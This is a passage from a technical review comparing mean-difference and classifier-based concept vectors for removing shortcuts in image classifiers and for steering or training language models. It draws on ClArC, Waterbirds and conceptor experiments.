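The pattern has the highest biased accuracy in five of the six cases with an inserted artifact. The standard errors in these cases are about 0.01, so most of the gaps are too large to be sampling error. The gap is clearest for the timestamp in VGG16, where the best filter raises accuracy from 0.28 to 0.37 and the pattern raises it to 0.69. All five vectors had the same λ in this case, so a weaker penalty doesn't explain the filters' results, provided the vectors also had the same length.

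Pahde and colleagues also measured artifact relevance, the share of an LRP heat map that falls on the artifact. In VGG16, the pattern lowered this share from 0.62 to 0.26 for the timestamp and from 0.51 to 0.31 for the band-aid. The best filter lowered it only to 0.54 and 0.43. In the other two networks, no vector lowered it by more than 0.03. In ResNet18, the pattern raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 0.54 to 0.73 but lowered artifact relevance only from 0.30 to 0.28, so a correction can appear to work by one measure and not by the other.

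The evidence from real artifacts is weaker. In VGG16, correcting for rulers raised biased accuracy from 0.72 to 0.79 with the pattern and to 0.77 with the best filter, but no vector improved on the uncorrected 0.75 for skin markers. ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 could gain at most 0.05 from correcting for band-aids. Pahde and colleagues also warn that the automatic masks they used to cut out the artifacts contain errors.

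The pattern's advantage in VGG16 also depends on the layer. When Pahde and colleagues corrected the network at each convolutional layer in turn, the pattern consistently gave better biased accuracy at the layers near the output. The VGG16 figures in the table come from the 11th of 13 layers for the inserted artifacts and the 12th for band-aids.

### What the correction costs

Penalising the pattern sometimes removes useful information. It reduced ResNet18's accuracy on clean skin photographs from 0.84 to 0.76, while penalising the best filter kept it at 0.83. Compared with that filter, the pattern gives accuracy 0.13 higher on images with timestamps and 0.07 lower on images without them, so its overall accuracy is better only if more than 35 percent of new images have timestamps. This threshold is 31 percent for the brightness artifact in EfficientNet-B0 and 6 percent for the timestamp in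 VGG16. Only 1 percent of the melanomas in the training data had timestamps, so if new images are similar, the filter would give better overall accuracy in all three cases. Someone who needs the network to work on the few images with timestamps might still choose the pattern.

ResNet18 was more accurate on brightened radiographs with a logistic regression filter (0.74) than with the pattern (0.67). Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals were correlated with the artifact's direction. All the brightened training images came from one age group, so a mean difference can easily include features of that group. Similar contamination may explain why the pattern for band-aids lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by 0.03 on both test sets.

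Correcting a model with a filter can also reduce its accuracy on clean data. For the brightness artifact in VGG16, the most successful filter, a support vector machine, reduced this accuracy from 0.78 to 0.69, while the pattern left it at 0.78. A filter contains directions that cancel distractors, and penalising these may stop the network from using useful information.

### Checking a corrected network with TCAV

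Pahde and colleagues also computed TCAV scores after the correction, using the change in each image's activation when they inserted the artifact. A score of 0.5 should mean that the artifact no longer influences the output. For brightness in VGG16, the score's distance from 0.5 fell from 0.29 to 0.14 with the pattern and to 0.24 with the best filter. In EfficientNet-B0, it fell from 0.46 to 0.37 with the pattern and to 0.44 with the best filter.

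The timestamp in VGG16 is an exception to Pahde and colleagues' statement that patterns gave the best results on this distance measure. Logistic regression reduced the distance to 0.07, while the pattern reduced it only to 0.10. But the network corrected with logistic regression correctly classified only 37 percent of the images with timestamps, compared with 69 percent for the network corrected with the pattern.

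The score is unsuited to this purpose because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities, while the penalty reduces their size. If a correction made every sensitivity a hundred times smaller, the score would stay the same. Large sensitivities would still give a perfect 0.5 if they were positive for half of the images and negative for the rest. The comparison also favours the pattern, which approximates the average activation change used in the test. Biased accuracy is better evidence because it directly measures the errors that the artifact causes.

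### A reproducibility study with few examples

Delzer and Bender tested shortcut removal under harder conditions, training ResNet18 networks on nine datasets, most with only 800 training images. In the harder versions, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98 percent of images, and each of the two groups of exceptions had eight training images and two validation images. They averaged accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut so that the common combinations wouldn't dominate.

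They used RR-ClArC and Projective ClArC (P-ClArC), which sets each activation's component along the concept vector to the average for images without the artifact. For both methods, they used the validation images to choose between a support vector machine's weights and the pattern. With P-ClArC, the pattern was better "most of the time". This fits the theory, since an orthogonal projection removes the class mean difference only if the vector points along it.

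They describe one case in which only the vector changes. The task was to tell primordial ovarian follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, and the shortcut was the follicle's size. The uncorrected network had an average group accuracy of 72.5 percent. The settings that did best on the validation images included a support vector machine and reached 76.6 percent on the test images. With the pattern and otherwise identical settings, accuracy would have been 81.1 percent, so choosing the vector by validation accuracy would have led to the worse one. However, the test set had only about 150 images in four unequal groups, so a few images could account for much of the difference.

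Delzer and Bender found that the layer was the most important setting for P-ClArC, and that the best layer could differ between two versions of the same dataset. In one version of a hair-colour task where gender was the shortcut, layer 1 gave the best validation accuracy but layer 6 gave the best test accuracy.

RR-ClArC was even more sensitive to its settings. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling people with a watermark as the shortcut, its accuracy was 68.7 percent with correct watermark labels and 57.0 percent with labels from an automatic method. In one of the rare groups, only 20 percent of the automatic labels were correct. Yet one of the 20 settings with the highest validation accuracy would have done about as well as the best network trained with correct labels. Delzer and Bender conclude that the concept vector was good enough and that they chose the wrong setting because validation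 images were mislabelled.

RR-ClArC usually came second to counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't use concept vectors. That method generates altered images that change the network's prediction. A person or a reliable model then labels them, and the network trains on those that expose a mistake. The method reached 79.6 percent on the watermarked photographs. Changing the correction method may therefore help more than choosing a better vector.

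### Waterbirds

Fel and colleagues used a similar penalty on Waterbirds, a set of images combining waterbirds and landbirds with water and land backgrounds. In the version they used, the background always matches the bird during training, so a network can learn to predict the labels from either one. A network that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

The penalty is the square of the output's attribution to the background concept, which measures how much the output responds when that concept changes. With this penalty, the image model DINOv2 reached what Fel and colleagues describe as ceiling accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, under three training methods. They used the pattern as the background's direction, and nearby directions worked about equally well. The penalty therefore seems to work despite some error in the vector,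 but it may not work if the error is as large as the angle between pattern and filter.

A correction can succeed even if the network still represents the background. Fel and colleagues distinguish relying on a concept from representing it, and their penalty targets only reliance. They also found that a quadratic classifier could still recover the background from the covariance of the activations after an orthogonal projection or LEACE was used to erase it. For instance, a neuron might have a mean of zero for both backgrounds but values of ±1 for land and ±3 for water. Any linear score of that neuron has the same mean for both backgrounds, but the square of its activation separates them perfectly.

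### Steering and training language models

The comparisons on language models in earlier sections gave mixed results. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark preferred the mean difference as the direction of truth, but Bajwa and Poesio later found that logistic regression worked better for steering one of three behaviours.

Fel and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector in training a language model to be less harmful. They gave lower rewards for responses that a detector classified as harmful. One detector was a mean difference computed from a frozen copy of the original model, and the others were classifiers updated as the model changed. At the same level of usefulness, the mean difference led to less harmful responses. It also left harmfulness easier to detect in the trained model.

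The pattern's success is surprising because the task is detection, where a filter should have the advantage. But training changes the model's responses, and a filter is the best detector only while the noise stays the same. The mean difference was also frozen while the classifiers were not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of vector, and a frozen classifier might have done as well.

Another approach replaces the single vector with a conceptor, a matrix that keeps many directions to different degrees. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, compute it from the covariance matrix R of the activations:

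C = R(R + λI)⁻¹

The conceptor C scales the component along a direction with variance r by r/(r + λ), so it preserves directions in which the examples vary a lot and shrinks the others. Conceptor steering multiplies each activation's deviation from a reference point by C, whereas adding a mean difference shifts every activation by the same amount.

If the examples come from two opposite groups, such as positive and negative reviews, part of the conceptor comes from the difference between the group means, **δ**. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues prove that this part points along

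(R_w + λI)⁻¹**δ**

where R_w is the average covariance within the groups. This is the direction of a ridge regression filter, so it approaches the pattern as λ grows. In one experiment, they set λ to the average variance of the activations. For the earlier example with correlated noise, that gives λ = 1.71 and a direction 9 degrees from the pattern, compared with 63 degrees for the unpenalised filter.

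Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues studied sentiment, political views and expressions of depression in five language models. Texts steered with conceptors beat the unsteered model's output at expressing the intended concept more often than texts steered with three methods based on means did. This is evidence that a single mean difference can leave out something useful for steering. It isn't evidence for using a classifier's weights instead, because a conceptor keeps many directions and rescales the activation rather than shifting it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also caution that some of the extra directions may reflect the topic or wording of the examples and not the concept.
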